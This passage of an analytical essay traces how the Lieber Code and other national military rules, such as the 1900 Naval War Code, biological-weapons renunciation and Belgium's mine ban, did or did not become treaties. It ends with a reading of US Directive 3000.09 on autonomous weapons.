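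"Basis" is vague, though. Drafters can copy an earlier text, adopt its list of subjects but write their own rules, or simply be encouraged that someone has made an attempt. Finding out which happened here requires comparing the articles side by side.

Even then, similar articles don't prove copying. Baxter thinks Lieber probably relied heavily on a German textbook of European international law by Heffter, and that he also consulted Grotius and other classical writers, although Lieber told Halleck, in a letter that Doty quotes, that he had "no guide, no ground-work, no text-book". European lawyers had read these books too. If Lieber's contribution lay in "summarizing and synthesizing existing works", as The American Scholar puts it, a rule that appears in both his Code and the treaty may have come to each from an older source. Exact wording is not much help either, because the diplomats worked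 in French, which lagen.nu lists as the authentic language of the Brussels Declaration. Better evidence would be an incidental detail that Lieber had no particular need to include but the later drafters kept.

### Five rules side by side

The Lieber Code, officially titled *Instructions for the Government of Armies of the United States*, covers all five subjects in the table. The Brussels articles come from the *Project of an International Declaration concerning the Laws and Customs of War*, and the 1899 articles come from the ICRC's *Convention (II) with Respect to the Laws and Customs of War*.

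| Subject | Lieber Code, 1863 | Brussels Declaration, 1874 | Hague Regulations, 1899 | What carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | Arts. 16 and 70: "wholly excluded from modern warfare" | Art. 13(a): bans "poison or poisoned weapons" | Art. 23(a): the same ban | Substance |
| Refusal of quarter | Art. 60: no troops may declare that they will give none, except "in great straits" | Art. 13(d): bans the declaration, with no exception | Art. 23(d): as in 1874 | Substance and perhaps some wording, without the exceptions |
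| Warning before bombardment | Art. 19: commanders warn "whenever admissible", but silence is no breach | Art. 16: the attacker must do all he can to warn, except in an assault | Art. 26: as in 1874 | Subject only; a courtesy became a duty |
| Lawful fighters | Arts. 49–52, 57 and 81–85: state authority, uniform, continuous service | Arts. 9–10: four conditions, with a looser test for sudden risings | Arts. 1–2: almost word for word as in 1874 | Subject, and the importance of occupation |
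| Prisoners | Arts. 49–80 and 119–133: prisoners of the government "and not of the captor" | Arts. 23–34: the same principle, with more detailed duties | Arts. 4–20: as in 1874, with additions | Substance and some wording |

The Hague Regulations kept the ban on poison intact, but of the five rules it is the weakest evidence of Lieber's influence, because Vattel had condemned poisoned weapons a century earlier and any code of the 1870s would probably have included the ban. The diplomats left out Lieber's penalty, under which a poisoner put himself "out of the pale of the law".

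The match on quarter is closer, since Lieber and the later drafters all prohibited declaring that no quarter would be given. The later drafters dropped almost all of Lieber's other provisions on quarter, including the commander's right to refuse prisoners in an emergency and the right to kill a captive whose corps gave no quarter. They added a ban on killing or wounding any enemy who had laid down his arms and surrendered. Lieber had come close to this in article 71, which set a death sentence for anyone who killed an enemy "already wholly disabled", but his exceptions on quarter weakened it.

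Lieber wrote that considerate commanders warned the enemy before a bombardment, but he excused those who did not, since "surprise may be a necessity". The Brussels drafters made the warning an obligation, except in a direct assault. In article 118, Lieber noted that besiegers had "sometimes requested" the besieged to point out museums, libraries and observatories so that the guns could avoid them. Article 17 of the Brussels text made this a duty too, requiring the besieged to mark such buildings with visible signs, and article 27 of the Hague Regulations keeps the rule. The ban on attacking undefended towns appears in both later texts but has no counterpart in Lieber.

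The definition of a lawful fighter is the part of the Regulations that draws least on Lieber. For Lieber, a man became a belligerent when a sovereign government armed him and he took the soldier's oath (article 57). The four Brussels conditions do not mention an oath, and they suit militias that a government has not formally enrolled. Lieber's article 51 required even a mass rising against an invader to be a "duly authorized levy", while the Brussels drafters accepted a spontaneous one. Dowdeswell, in *The Brussels Peace Conference of 1874*, connects the modern rules on who may fight with a new ideal of warfare that the conference tried to express after the Franco-Prussian War. French irregulars were a more recent problem for European governments than Confederate guerrillas. The drafters did keep the idea, from Lieber or the older law behind him, that a rising is lawful before the enemy occupies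 the district. Lieber let the occupier execute those who rose afterwards, but the treaty has no rule for them.

The best evidence that the Hague Regulations draw on the Lieber Code is in the articles on prisoners. Lieber wrote in article 50 that an army could hold citizens who accompanied the enemy, "such as sutlers, editors, or reporters of journals, or contractors". (A sutler followed an army and sold provisions to the men.) Article 34 of the Brussels text covers "correspondents, newspaper reporters, sutlers, contractors", and article 13 of the Hague Regulations has practically the same list. Such an incidental detail seems more likely to have been copied, though another drafter might have thought of these trades independently.

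Several neighbouring rules fit the same pattern. A prisoner must state his true rank. No captor can force him to accept parole, which is release in return for a promise not to fight, and no government has to offer it. If he escapes, rejoins his army and is captured again, his captors may not punish him for the earlier escape. Under Lieber's article 104, a spy who returned safely to his own army could not later be punished for spying, and articles 21 and 31 of the two later texts, respectively, contain the same rule. The rules on armistices are also similar, including the division between general and local ones. But Vattel had already divided truces that way, so this last parallel shows only that the drafters all worked from the same tradition.

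The American army had rules on prisoners before the Lieber Code. Davis quotes regulations by General Winfield Scott, in force from 1825 to 1835, that placed prisoners under "the safeguard of the national faith and honour" and promised them every indulgence compatible with safe-keeping.

### What the diplomats left out or reversed

Neither later text has an article on retaliation, which Lieber had treated as an army's main protection against a lawless enemy. Under Scott's regulations, American troops were to be "slow to retaliate" on the unarmed, whereas Lieber made every prisoner liable to retaliation. Reprisals remained legal despite the omission in 1899, because the Martens Clause left cases the regulations did not cover to general international law, which still allowed reprisals. Article 50 came closest to a written limit, prohibiting a general penalty on a population for the acts of individuals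 unless the population was collectively responsible. States did not ban reprisals against prisoners until 1929.

The diplomats also left out Lieber's permission to starve unarmed enemies and to drive civilians back into a besieged town, but they did not prohibit either practice. States prohibited the starvation of civilians as a method of warfare in the first Additional Protocol of 1977.

The Regulations also left out the articles on slavery and colour. The European governments at Brussels did not need rules about people who escaped from slavery across military lines, and they had agreed not to deal with civil wars. But the Regulations also omit Lieber's principle that soldiers of every "class, color, or condition" deserved the same status, which could obviously have been applied to colonial troops and colonial wars. Davis noted in 1907 that article 1 did not specify whether armies could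 employ men of "uncivilized or partly civilized races". He saw no reason to change this, and left the matter to the general laws of war.

Lieber began his treatment of violence with what military necessity permitted, then listed what it could not excuse. He added that "sharp wars are brief", so vigorous fighting was better for humanity. The corresponding chapter of the Hague Regulations begins instead by stating that the right of belligerents to choose means of injuring the enemy "is not unlimited" (article 22). The Regulations do not define necessity in general but mention it in particular rules, such as the ban on destroying enemy property unless the necessities of war "imperatively" demand it. On a plain reading, a commander could plead necessity only where an article mentioned it. The change was smaller than it looks, though, because the states declared in the preamble that they wanted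 to reduce the evils of war only "so far as military necessities permit", and several articles require a commander only to do what is possible.

In occupied territory the diplomats reversed some of Lieber's rules outright:

- Lieber let a commander demand an oath of temporary allegiance from magistrates and civil officers and expel those who refused (article 26). The Regulations forbid any pressure on the population to take an oath to the hostile power (article 45).
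- He let a conquering state remove works of art and libraries and leave their ownership to the peace treaty (article 36). The Regulations prohibit their seizure (article 56).
- He assumed that armies would force local people to act as guides (article 93). The Regulations prohibit compelling inhabitants to take part in operations against their own country (article 44), which on a natural reading covers guiding an invader.
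- He let the occupier suspend local law by order (article 6). The Regulations require the occupier to respect it "unless absolutely prevented" (article 43).

Not every change favoured the weaker party. Lieber, writing during the American Civil War, held that a prisoner should suffer neither death "nor any other punishment" merely for trying to escape (article 77). Article 8 of the Hague Regulations, drafted in peacetime 36 years later, allowed disciplinary punishment for recaptured prisoners.

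### What was new in 1899

Davis listed the articles of 1899 that had no forerunner in the Brussels draft. These articles created an information bureau on prisoners in each belligerent country, gave relief societies access to the camps, allowed captured officers their pay, and protected prisoners' worship and wills. The rule against collective penalties was also new. Davis should have added article 20, on sending prisoners home quickly after peace is made, and he wrongly included the internment of foreign troops by neutral states, which articles 53 to 55 of the Brussels text already covered.

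Some of these rules could never have worked as an order to one army. Article 16 exempts prisoners' letters and parcels from postage in the sender's country, the recipient's country and every country between them, but a American general had no authority over foreign post offices. The information bureaux likewise depended on officials in enemy and neutral states keeping the same kind of records. Lieber had left such cooperation to agreements between the two sides in a particular war.

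The US Army found that the Hague Regulations were no substitute for the Lieber Code. *Rules of Land Warfare* (1914), the army manual that replaced the Code (General Orders No. 100), says that it was essential to make "many additions" to the Hague and Geneva texts, which did not cover their subjects exhaustively. It also says that it contains "everything vital" from the Code. The need to carry these parts over suggests that the Hague Regulations had not included all of them.

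### How historians have explained the resemblance

Doty gives the Code the most credit. He calls it "the root of the family tree", and rejects the comparison to a quarry from which later drafters took what they liked. In his account, each text was the basis of the next. He thinks this matters legally, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties recognises that a treaty's preparatory work can help to interpret it. If each text descends so directly from the last, the preparatory work of the 1907 convention would include everything back to 1863.

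The link between the Brussels conference of 1874 and the Hague Regulations is well established. The Hague drafters reused Brussels articles almost verbatim, and in their preamble they praised the conference's "wise and generous foresight" without mentioning Lieber. The link between his Code and the Russian draft is harder to establish, although Martens had certainly studied the Code, and the list of newspaper reporters and sutlers also suggests a connection.

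Doty's legal conclusion is less convincing than his account of how the Regulations derive from the Code. A lawyer who used Lieber's article 60 to interpret the Hague rule on quarter would bring back the exception for a commander in great straits, which the diplomats had removed. Where the two texts differ, the Code is at most evidence of what states chose not to adopt.

Davis is a less reliable source than he appears. He told the American delegates that the Hague Regulations derived in great part from the Institute of International Law's Oxford Manual, which he dated ten years too late. He also believed that the "Brussels rules" were a draft the Institute had discussed at meetings in that city, but governments had negotiated them. He was also a warm admirer of Lieber, and in *Doctor Francis Lieber's Instructions for the Government of Armies in the Field* (1907) he doubted whether any other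 American writer on international law had rendered "a more important service to humanity".

The remark he attributes to Martens deserves more weight. Martens had a reason to compliment the Americans in 1899, when they were attending the same conference, but he had praised the Code in similar terms to a Russian minister in 1872, when he had no such reason. Even so, his remark was about later "efforts" and does not mean that the drafters copied Lieber's articles.

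Baxter considered the Hague rules very largely inspired by the Code, but recorded two dissenting opinions in a footnote. The English jurist T. E. Holland thought some of Lieber's rules more severe than those that would apply "in a war between two independent States". The Belgian Ernest Nys stressed that Lieber had been writing with a civil war in mind. Both objections fit the comparison fairly well, since the diplomats softened Lieber's rules on quarter, bombardment and occupation, and dropped what was specific to the American Civil War. But neither objection shows that they ignored him, because they could have borrowed from the Code while softening it.

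Holquist gives the main credit to Russia rather than the United States. Russian officials drafted all the preparatory materials for the Brussels conference and the first Hague Conference, and the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *By Right of War*, a summary of his larger project, gives the Russian empire "a preeminent role" in codifying the law of war. This is compatible with much of what Doty says, since Holquist also traces the intellectual origins of the Russian initiatives to the Lieber Code. He argues that these ideas needed a government willing to draft a treaty and invite others to discuss it, and the American government did neither.

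The historian John Fabian Witt is more interested in what the Code was for. According to Basile (2013), in *International Law as American History*, Witt argues in *Lincoln's Code* (2012) that the Code is better understood as Lincoln's than as Lieber's because it helped to carry out emancipation. On this reading, the Code was deliberately severe because the Union was fighting a hard war to destroy slavery and wanted a law that permitted such a war. Paul Finkelman agrees in *Francis Lieber and the Modern Law of War* that slavery was central to the Code. But he complains that Witt never explains why slavery was so central to American policy, and he rejects Witt's attempt to blame the Code for the American army's later conduct.

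If Witt is right about the Code's purpose, the diplomats discarded the parts that mattered most to Lincoln's government, those on emancipation and on the wide powers of an army fighting for a great cause. They kept the routine rules on prisoners, flags of truce and armistices, which any two armies need whatever they are fighting about. This doesn't refute Doty, since a text can influence later ones in ways its sponsors did not plan, but it makes it hard to argue that the Hague states were continuing an American project.

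In *A different sense of humanity* (2012), a study of the Code's rules on occupation, Rotem Giladi similarly warns that later lawyers find provisions resembling modern humanitarian law and assume that Lieber shared its aims. Occupation is a good test because at least 40 of the Code's 157 articles concern it, according to the Lieber Institute's *Occupation Resistance, War-Rebels, and the Lieber Code*. Lieber promised protection to peaceful inhabitants, but he also required their strict obedience and set the death penalty for anyone who gave their own government information about the occupying army (article 92). Protection was partly a means to public order. This was an old idea. Grotius had advised conquerors that they could gain territory by force but needed justice to keep it.

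The Lieber Institute's *Is the Lieber Code Humanitarian?* adds that Lieber admired Henry Dunant's work for the wounded but had a different aim, which was to give officers practical guidance. Giladi's warning seems right, and it explains why similar articles can have such different effects. Respect for local law was a policy that a commander under the Lieber Code could adopt or abandon, but the Regulations made it a duty of the occupier.

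### Text, form and proof

The Lieber Code was a limited source for the text of the Hague Regulations. Some rules on prisoners and spies probably came from it, by way of Bluntschli and the Russian draft. The ban on poison and much of the law on armistices could have come from older books. The diplomats wrote their own rules on bombardment, lawful fighters and occupation, although Lieber had covered these subjects. Carnahan's phrase "directly adapted" is therefore too strong for the Regulations as a whole, and it fits the chapter on prisoners best.

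The Lieber Code's contribution to the form of the Regulations is clearer. Lieber showed that most of the law of war would fit into short numbered articles. But in a notebook that Baxter cites, he admitted that he sometimes had "to keep the mean between a code and a textbook", and many of his articles contain history, definitions or moral argument. The Brussels drafters cut nearly all of this and needed only 56 articles. The 1899 treaty returned to Lieber's form in another way, by requiring each government to issue instructions to its troops.

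The Code's influence is best documented as proof that such rules were workable, because Martens used it that way when he proposed a conference in 1872. His argument did not depend on any particular article, so the diplomats could accept Lieber's example while rewriting much of his text.

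## Which other national military rules became treaties, and which did not?

The Lieber Code is a single case, and its success may have been luck. The closest comparison is another American order, the code for war at sea that the US Navy issued in 1900. Its author hoped it would lead to a treaty, as Lieber's had, but the Navy withdrew it less than four years later.

### The Naval War Code of 1900

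Captain Charles Stockton, president of the Naval War College in Rhode Island, wrote the code at the request of the Secretary of the Navy. President McKinley approved it, and the Navy Department published it in June 1900 "for the use of the Navy and for the information of all concerned". Stockton drew a good deal on Lieber, and his article 54 applied the army's rules on land warfare, which were still Lieber's, to the navy wherever they fitted. Like Lieber, he also had ambitions for his code abroad. According to *International Law Discussions*, the college's report on its 1903 conferences, he drew up the code hoping that the United States might offer it to other countries as an international draft.

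At first the code was well received abroad. Holland, the English jurist who had found some of Lieber's rules too severe, wrote to *The Times* in April 1901 that the British Navy could use something similar. He liked its brevity and its "frank acceptance of responsibility". That month a member of the House of Commons asked the government about the code's rules on cutting submarine cables (Hansard, 1901).

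Holland also noticed that Stockton had often taken sides on questions that states still disputed. Britain claimed a right to search neutral merchant ships even when a warship of their own country escorted them, and article 30 contradicted this. Article 14 exempted coastal fishing boats from capture. Article 7 prohibited false colours, meaning approaching an enemy under another country's flag, although the accepted view was that a warship could do this. A year later Holland warned that Britain could not issue such a code until its government had decided its position on each disputed point.

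The code bound the American navy but no navy it might have to fight, so an enemy captain could lawfully do things that an American captain could not, such as flying false colours. Officers at the Naval War College spent part of the summer of 1903 on this problem. Stockton had allowed reprisals in article 8, but these would not have helped, because the enemy would not have broken any law. Lieber largely avoided the difficulty by writing down rules that he believed already bound both armies.

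The officers unanimously recommended that the United States seek an international conference and offer the code there as a draft. They also recommended that the Navy withdraw the order in the meantime, so that American delegates "might be unrestrained". They presumably meant that a government has little to bargain with once it has conceded the point. The code itself reflected this reasoning on private property at sea. The United States had long wanted a treaty to protect such property from capture, but Stockton's article 14 still let American ships capture enemy property.

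The Navy revoked the order in 1904. Secretary of State Elihu Root explained why in his instructions to the American delegates to the Hague Conference of 1907, reprinted in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *American Foreign Policy* (1920). He wrote that many of the rules would have put American ships at a disadvantage against navies not bound by them, though the government had not changed its mind about the rules themselves. The Naval War College Archives' *Charles H. Stockton papers* gives a different explanation, that foreign nations questioned whether a president should have approved such a code. Root's account is more credible because he wrote it only three years after the event, his reason matches the one the officers gave in 1903, and both he and they described the foreign reaction as favourable.

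Root told the delegates to offer the code, with the college's amendments, as a starting point for rules on war at sea. The conference adopted eight conventions on separate naval subjects instead of a naval code, according to the Office of the Historian's *International Diplomatic Conferences*. They covered subjects including mines, bombardment, hospital ships and the rights of neutrals, and some contain rules similar to Stockton's. The convention on bombardment protects undefended ports much as his article 4 did. The convention on capture, which the United States ratified in 1909 according to *Convention-Naval Captures* (1907), exempts coastal fishing boats and protects the mail. But Holland pointed out that the Institute of International Law had approved substantially the same bombardment rules in 1896, at his urging, and that Stockton probably took the rule on fishing boats from a recent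 US Supreme Court decision. As with Lieber and poison, the similarity does not prove that the diplomats copied the code.

Ten naval powers met in London in December 1908 to settle the remaining questions, mainly blockade and contraband (goods that a belligerent may seize on their way to the enemy). The Naval War College notes that Stockton was one of the two American delegates. The other was George Grafton Wilson, the lawyer who had written up the college's conclusions in 1903. The resulting Declaration of London of 1909 exempted neutral ships under escort from search. Stockton had done the same, but Britain had always refused to. The British government signed the Declaration, but in 1911 the House of Lords rejected the bill to put the new system into effect, and no state ever ratified the Declaration. Britain and France applied it in 1914 with their own changes and abandoned it in 1916.

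Britain's position probably affected the outcome more than the quality of Stockton's draft did. According to Global Maritime History, Britain, as the leading sea power, had kept naval law off the agenda for decades. It attended the Brussels conference of 1874 only after every invited government had promised not to discuss naval law, and in 1893 it curtly rejected a Dutch proposal for talks. No single government had that kind of control over the law of land war. Germany disliked much of the Brussels text, but several other countries had armies of comparable size, and Russia was willing to sponsor a code.

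### New weapons at The Hague in 1899

Stockton repeated a ban on dropping projectiles from balloons in article 3 of his code. States had adopted this ban at The Hague in 1899 as one of three declarations on weapons, in the same weeks as the convention on land warfare. The other two dealt with asphyxiating gas and expanding bullets. All three came out of the Russian programme for the conference, rather than from an army's instructions to its own soldiers. They are still worth comparing with the land-war rules because the same governments were dealing with new weapons and soldiers' conduct at the same time.

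Most of the Russian proposals on weapons failed. Frederick Holls, secretary to the American delegation, recorded the votes in *The Peace Conference at the Hague* (1900). Delegates rejected a ban on more powerful gunpowder unanimously and a ban on new high explosives by twelve votes to nine. Automatic rifles existed, but no army had yet adopted them; nine states voted to ban them, six voted against and six abstained. Captain William Crozier, the American army delegate, observed that Russia was the only great power willing to accept limits on inventions that would make its army more efficient. His own government had told its delegates in their instructions that better weapons had generally made wars less frequent and less exhausting.

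States agreed to ban bombing from balloons in 1899 because balloons were of little military use. A subcommittee had voted to make the ban permanent, but Crozier persuaded the full committee to limit it to five years. He argued that bombs dropped from existing balloons would hit bystanders without helping the attacker, but that later inventions might change this. Britain did not join. The ban expired in September 1905, after aircraft had improved. In August 1907 thirty states supported renewing it, according to *The Peace Convention*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, but five voted against, including France and Russia, and Germany would agree only if everyone did. The introduction to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899* reports that Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify the renewal. The renewed ban applied only in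 wars between its parties, so it did not prevent the bombing of cities between 1914 and 1918.

The same debate produced a more lasting result when states that could not agree to ban bombing from the air agreed to add the words "by whatever means" to article 25 of the Hague Regulations, which prohibits attacks on undefended towns. This extended an existing rule to aircraft, which hardly existed as weapons yet, without requiring any government to give them up. The wording won agreement but gave towns limited protection, because belligerents could and did argue about which towns were defended.

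The American delegation cast the only vote against the ban on gas shells. Its naval member, Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, the best-known naval strategist of the time, gave three reasons. First, no army had a working gas shell, so the delegates could not know whether it would cause more suffering than was needed to disable an enemy. He thought states could vote intelligently only after somebody had built one. Second, people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel and treacherous too, and every navy now used them. Third, he thought it illogical to be squeamish about gas when everyone accepted that a torpedo could drown four or five hundred sailors at midnight with scarcely a chance of escape.

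His first point was reasonable in 1899, but it assumed that governments would be as free to choose later. By the time armies knew what gas could do, they were using it. The declaration covered only projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread gas. Early in the war, Germany fired shells that also contained shrapnel, and at Ypres in April 1915 it released chlorine from cylinders, which were not projectiles. Germany, France and Britain were all parties to the declaration, but both sides soon used ordinary gas shells, which it clearly prohibited.

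Expanding bullets caused the most bitter argument, because the British army already had them. Its troops in India used the dum-dum, whose hard jacket left a little of the lead core exposed at the tip so that the bullet spread on impact. Sir John Ardagh told the conference that the ordinary British bullet did not stop a determined attacker, and gave the example of a man in India who had walked to a British hospital with five bullet wounds. He added that the dum-dum's bad reputation came from German experiments with a different bullet. The committee voted for the ban by twenty to two, with Britain and the United States against and Portugal abstaining.

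Crozier objected that a ban describing how a bullet was made would leave designers free to invent something crueller, such as a bullet that turned end over end in the body. He was not defending an American weapon, since his army was content with its ordinary bullet. He wanted to prohibit any bullet that did more than put a man out of action, and warned against trying "to cover a principle by the specification of details". The conference never voted on his amendment. The gas cylinders later used at Ypres were the kind of evasion he had predicted for bullets.

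He turned out to be mostly wrong about bullets. Britain joined the declarations on bullets and gas on 30 August 1907 (UK Foreign Office, *Accession of the United Kingdom to the Declarations Signed at The Hague*, 1907). By 1918 no major army had made expanding bullets its standard rifle ammunition, though each side accused the other of using them. Coupland and Loye, in *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets* (2003), consider the ban to have become customary law. The ban had the narrow technical wording that Crozier disliked and, like the declaration on gas, applied only in wars between its parties. It probably fared better than the gas declaration because armies had so little to lose. They had adopted fully jacketed bullets because bare lead clogged the rifling of the new small-bore guns, and most of them saw no need to change, whereas gas seemed to offer a way to end the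 stalemate in the trenches.

The convention on land warfare did better than any of the three declarations, but the American delegates were cautious even about the convention. They withheld their signatures until officials could compare the text with the US Army's existing rules. The United States ratified it in 1902.

### Biological weapons, 1969–1972

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce. The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and possession of such weapons. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972, less than two and a half years after Nixon's first announcement, the shortest time in which any American military rule has become a treaty.

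Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968 and presented a draft in July 1969, four months before Nixon's announcement, in which he endorsed the draft's aims. The main obstacle was the Soviet Union, which wanted to deal with chemical and biological weapons together. It gave way in March 1971, and that August the two superpowers presented identical drafts. The American decision made a treaty much easier to reach, because the United States was no longer asking others to give up weapons it meant to keep, but it may not have been the reason the Soviet Union changed its position.

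The United States also lost little by giving up biological weapons. The government's reviews in 1969 had found them slow and unpredictable, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It also had reason to discourage a weapon that poorer countries could afford. Nixon's generals valued chemical weapons more, and in the same announcement he promised only not to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals first, and he kept the stockpile. States did not conclude a treaty banning chemical weapons until 1993. The same president made both decisions on the same day, which makes the two cases easier to compare than most in the history of arms control. But chemical weapons were also harder to ban because many of their ingredients have civilian uses.

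The convention did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union, one of its three depositary governments, secretly expanded its biological programme after signing, as Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. A national decision can lead quickly to a treaty that all the main powers join, but one of them may still violate it.

### Weapons reviews, 1974–1977

In October 1974 the Department of Defense issued an instruction requiring its lawyers to check whether new weapons were lawful before the armed forces acquired them. Sweden set up a review body the same year. In June 1977 states adopted Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 requires each party to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Judging by the dates alone, this resembles the history of the Lieber Code, since two governments made a rule for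 their own forces and it became treaty law three years later.

The drafting history does not support that reading, because the ICRC had already included an article on reviewing new weapons in the draft protocol it circulated in 1973, before either government acted. The Vietnam War had intensified a debate over napalm, fragmentation bombs and high-velocity rifle bullets, and the American and Swedish rules and article 36 most likely all came from that debate. Diplomats could not agree in the 1970s to ban particular weapons in the protocol, and they took up that subject separately in the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). They could accept a duty to review weapons because each government conducts its own reviews and need not publish the results.

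Most states have since joined the protocol, including Russia, China, Britain and France. The United States signed it but has never ratified it. The Pentagon's own rules have arguably done more than the treaty, because American lawyers review new weapons under them, while only a minority of the states bound by article 36 are known to have a regular review procedure.

### Landmines, 1995–1997

Belgium became the first country to ban antipersonnel mines by law in March 1995. In December 1997, 122 states signed a treaty in Ottawa banning their use, production, stockpiling and transfer. The national law came before the treaty text, and Belgium helped bring about the treaty by hosting a large preparatory conference in June 1997. But Belgium was one of many contributors. A coalition of charities had campaigned for a ban since 1992, the year the United States suspended its exports of mines.

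The decisive steps came from elsewhere. In May 1996 the parties to the CCW, who work by consensus, agreed only to tighten the existing restrictions on mines. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return within fourteen months to sign a complete ban. Austria wrote the draft, and states negotiated it in Oslo under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, so no single government could block the text. When the United States asked for an exception for the mines defending South Korea, the other delegations refused.

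Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out as well. The treaty's supporters had given up on the largest military powers to get a complete ban, and the ban influenced some governments that never joined. The treaty's weakness appeared when its members' own security changed. Belgium, which has no hostile neighbour, lost little by giving up mines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all border Russia or its ally Belarus, and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine they decided they needed mines again. All five left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026.

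### What the successes had in common

| National rule | Issuer | Years to treaty | Main sponsor of the treaty | Did the major military powers join? | Did the rule cost its issuer anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieber Code, 1863 | United States | 36 | Russia | Yes | Little; it left wide room for military necessity |
| None (the weapons declarations of 1899) | None | None | Russia | Bullets and gas: all but the United States by 1907. Balloons: only Britain and the United States after 1907 | No issuer; for the parties, bullets cost little and gas much more |
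| Naval War Code, 1900 | United States | 7, for some of its subjects | Russia and the United States in 1907; Britain in 1909 | Unevenly in 1907; nobody ratified the 1909 text | Yes; it gave up lawful methods that enemies kept |
| Renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | United States | 2 | Britain, then the two superpowers | Yes, though France and China waited until 1984 | An arsenal of doubtful military value |
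| Weapons-review rules, 1974 | United States and Sweden | 3, but the treaty draft came first | ICRC | Most, but not the United States | Lawyers' time and some delay |
| Landmine law, 1995 | Belgium | Under 3 | Canada, with Austria and others | No | Little |

In each case that led to a treaty in force, the issuer could accept its own rule even if no one else followed it. Belgium did not need mines, and the Pentagon could review its weapons whatever other governments did. The Naval War Code is the only instruction in the table that did not meet this condition, and the Navy withdrew it for that reason. The officers of 1903 and Root in 1907 both gave this as their reason, so the condition does not depend only on a pattern in the table and is the best supported of the conditions.

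Every treaty also needed a sponsor, and the country that issued the national rule seldom filled that role alone. Russia sponsored the land-war rules, Britain the ban on biological weapons and Canada the ban on mines. The sponsor need not be a government, as the ICRC's role in weapons reviews shows. Rules issued by powerful countries were no more likely to become treaties, since Belgium's rule became one within three years while the American naval code did not.

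The sponsor then had to win over any state that could stop the project, or proceed without it. Britain had the largest navy, so no law of naval warfare could work without its support. The United States could not stop the mine ban in the same way, because the Oslo conference could decide by vote and the other states thought a treaty worth having without American participation. In going ahead, however, the ban's supporters accepted a treaty that did not bind the largest armies.

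Finally, rules lasted better when governments already knew what they were giving up. Armies had long experience of taking prisoners, and by 1969 the United States had worked on biological weapons for more than two decades. In 1899 nobody knew how useful aircraft or gas would be, which made it easy for states to agree to ban them, and the agreements failed once the weapons proved useful. Knowledge was not enough by itself. The countries that left the mine ban had understood mines well when they joined, but they later expected to need them more.

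These conditions are a weak basis for prediction. With five national rules and four conditions, some pattern was likely to appear by chance. The cases are also not independent, because the Lieber Code and the Naval War Code came from the same country and passed through the same series of conferences. "Cost" is partly judged with hindsight, and someone who knows that a rule survived will be inclined to rate it low on this condition. In two of the five cases, a draft treaty existed before the national rule, so the idea cannot have come from that rule.

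The selection of cases is a more serious problem. Historians remember the Lieber Code and Belgium's mine law because treaties followed, and the Naval War Code because its author and Root left a clear record of what went wrong. Armies have issued hundreds of manuals and directives since 1863, and nobody has counted how many met all four conditions but never reached a conference.

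## What do national directives on autonomous weapons require?

Directive 3000.09 consists mostly of instructions to the officials who design, test and buy American weapons. It does not ban any class of weapon. For a machine that would find and kill people on its own, the directive specifies which tests it must pass and which officials must approve it. With their approval, the armed forces may build and use it.

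Just Security suggests that, on a natural reading, the directive means the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. That is true only in the sense that such a weapon is unauthorised until senior officials approve it. The difference between requiring approval and banning these weapons mattered in early 2026, when the AI company Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that barred its models from fully autonomous weapons, a prohibition that the Pentagon's own policy does not contain. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the Pentagon's response as "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

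### Autonomous, supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense classifies weapons by what a person has decided before the weapon strikes. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets on its own once activated. Some autonomous weapons are also "operator-supervised", so a person can stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may do almost everything else by itself, including finding and tracking possible targets, choosing when to fire and steering to the point of impact.

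The directive's examples of a specific target group are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A type of target, such as one model of tank, is not a specific group. A munition is therefore semi-autonomous if an operator sends it against one column of tanks, but autonomous if it may attack any tank of a given model that it encounters.

Just Security objects that the Pentagon does not explain how tightly bounded a target group must be. The objection is weak for broad categories, which the text excludes outright, but the magazine also gives a harder case. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definition does not settle whether the drones may now hunt for the tanks one by one, or whether the commander's approval of the original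 target covers this.

Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous also depends on how the armed forces intend to use it, so identical hardware can fall into either class. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. But an operator still decides whether it attacks, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited by Just Security, and this makes it semi-autonomous in practice. "Fire and forget" missiles, which find their target after launch, also count as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the missile will detect only the targets they chose. The Israeli Harpy, which has searched for and attacked enemy radars since the early 1990s, was arguably autonomous under the definition the Pentagon wrote two decades later.

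### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever force is used. This is the directive's central standard, but its glossary doesn't define it, though it does define "failure" and "operator". The omission was deliberate, and the American mission to the United Nations explained in a 2016 statement that the right level varies with the weapon and its surroundings.

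The standard does not require anyone to control the weapon by hand. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, which advises American legislators, as explaining that people must be involved in deciding "how, when, where, and why the weapon will be employed". A commander could therefore meet the standard by studying an area, judging that a weapon would be lawful and useful there, and launching it to choose its own targets.

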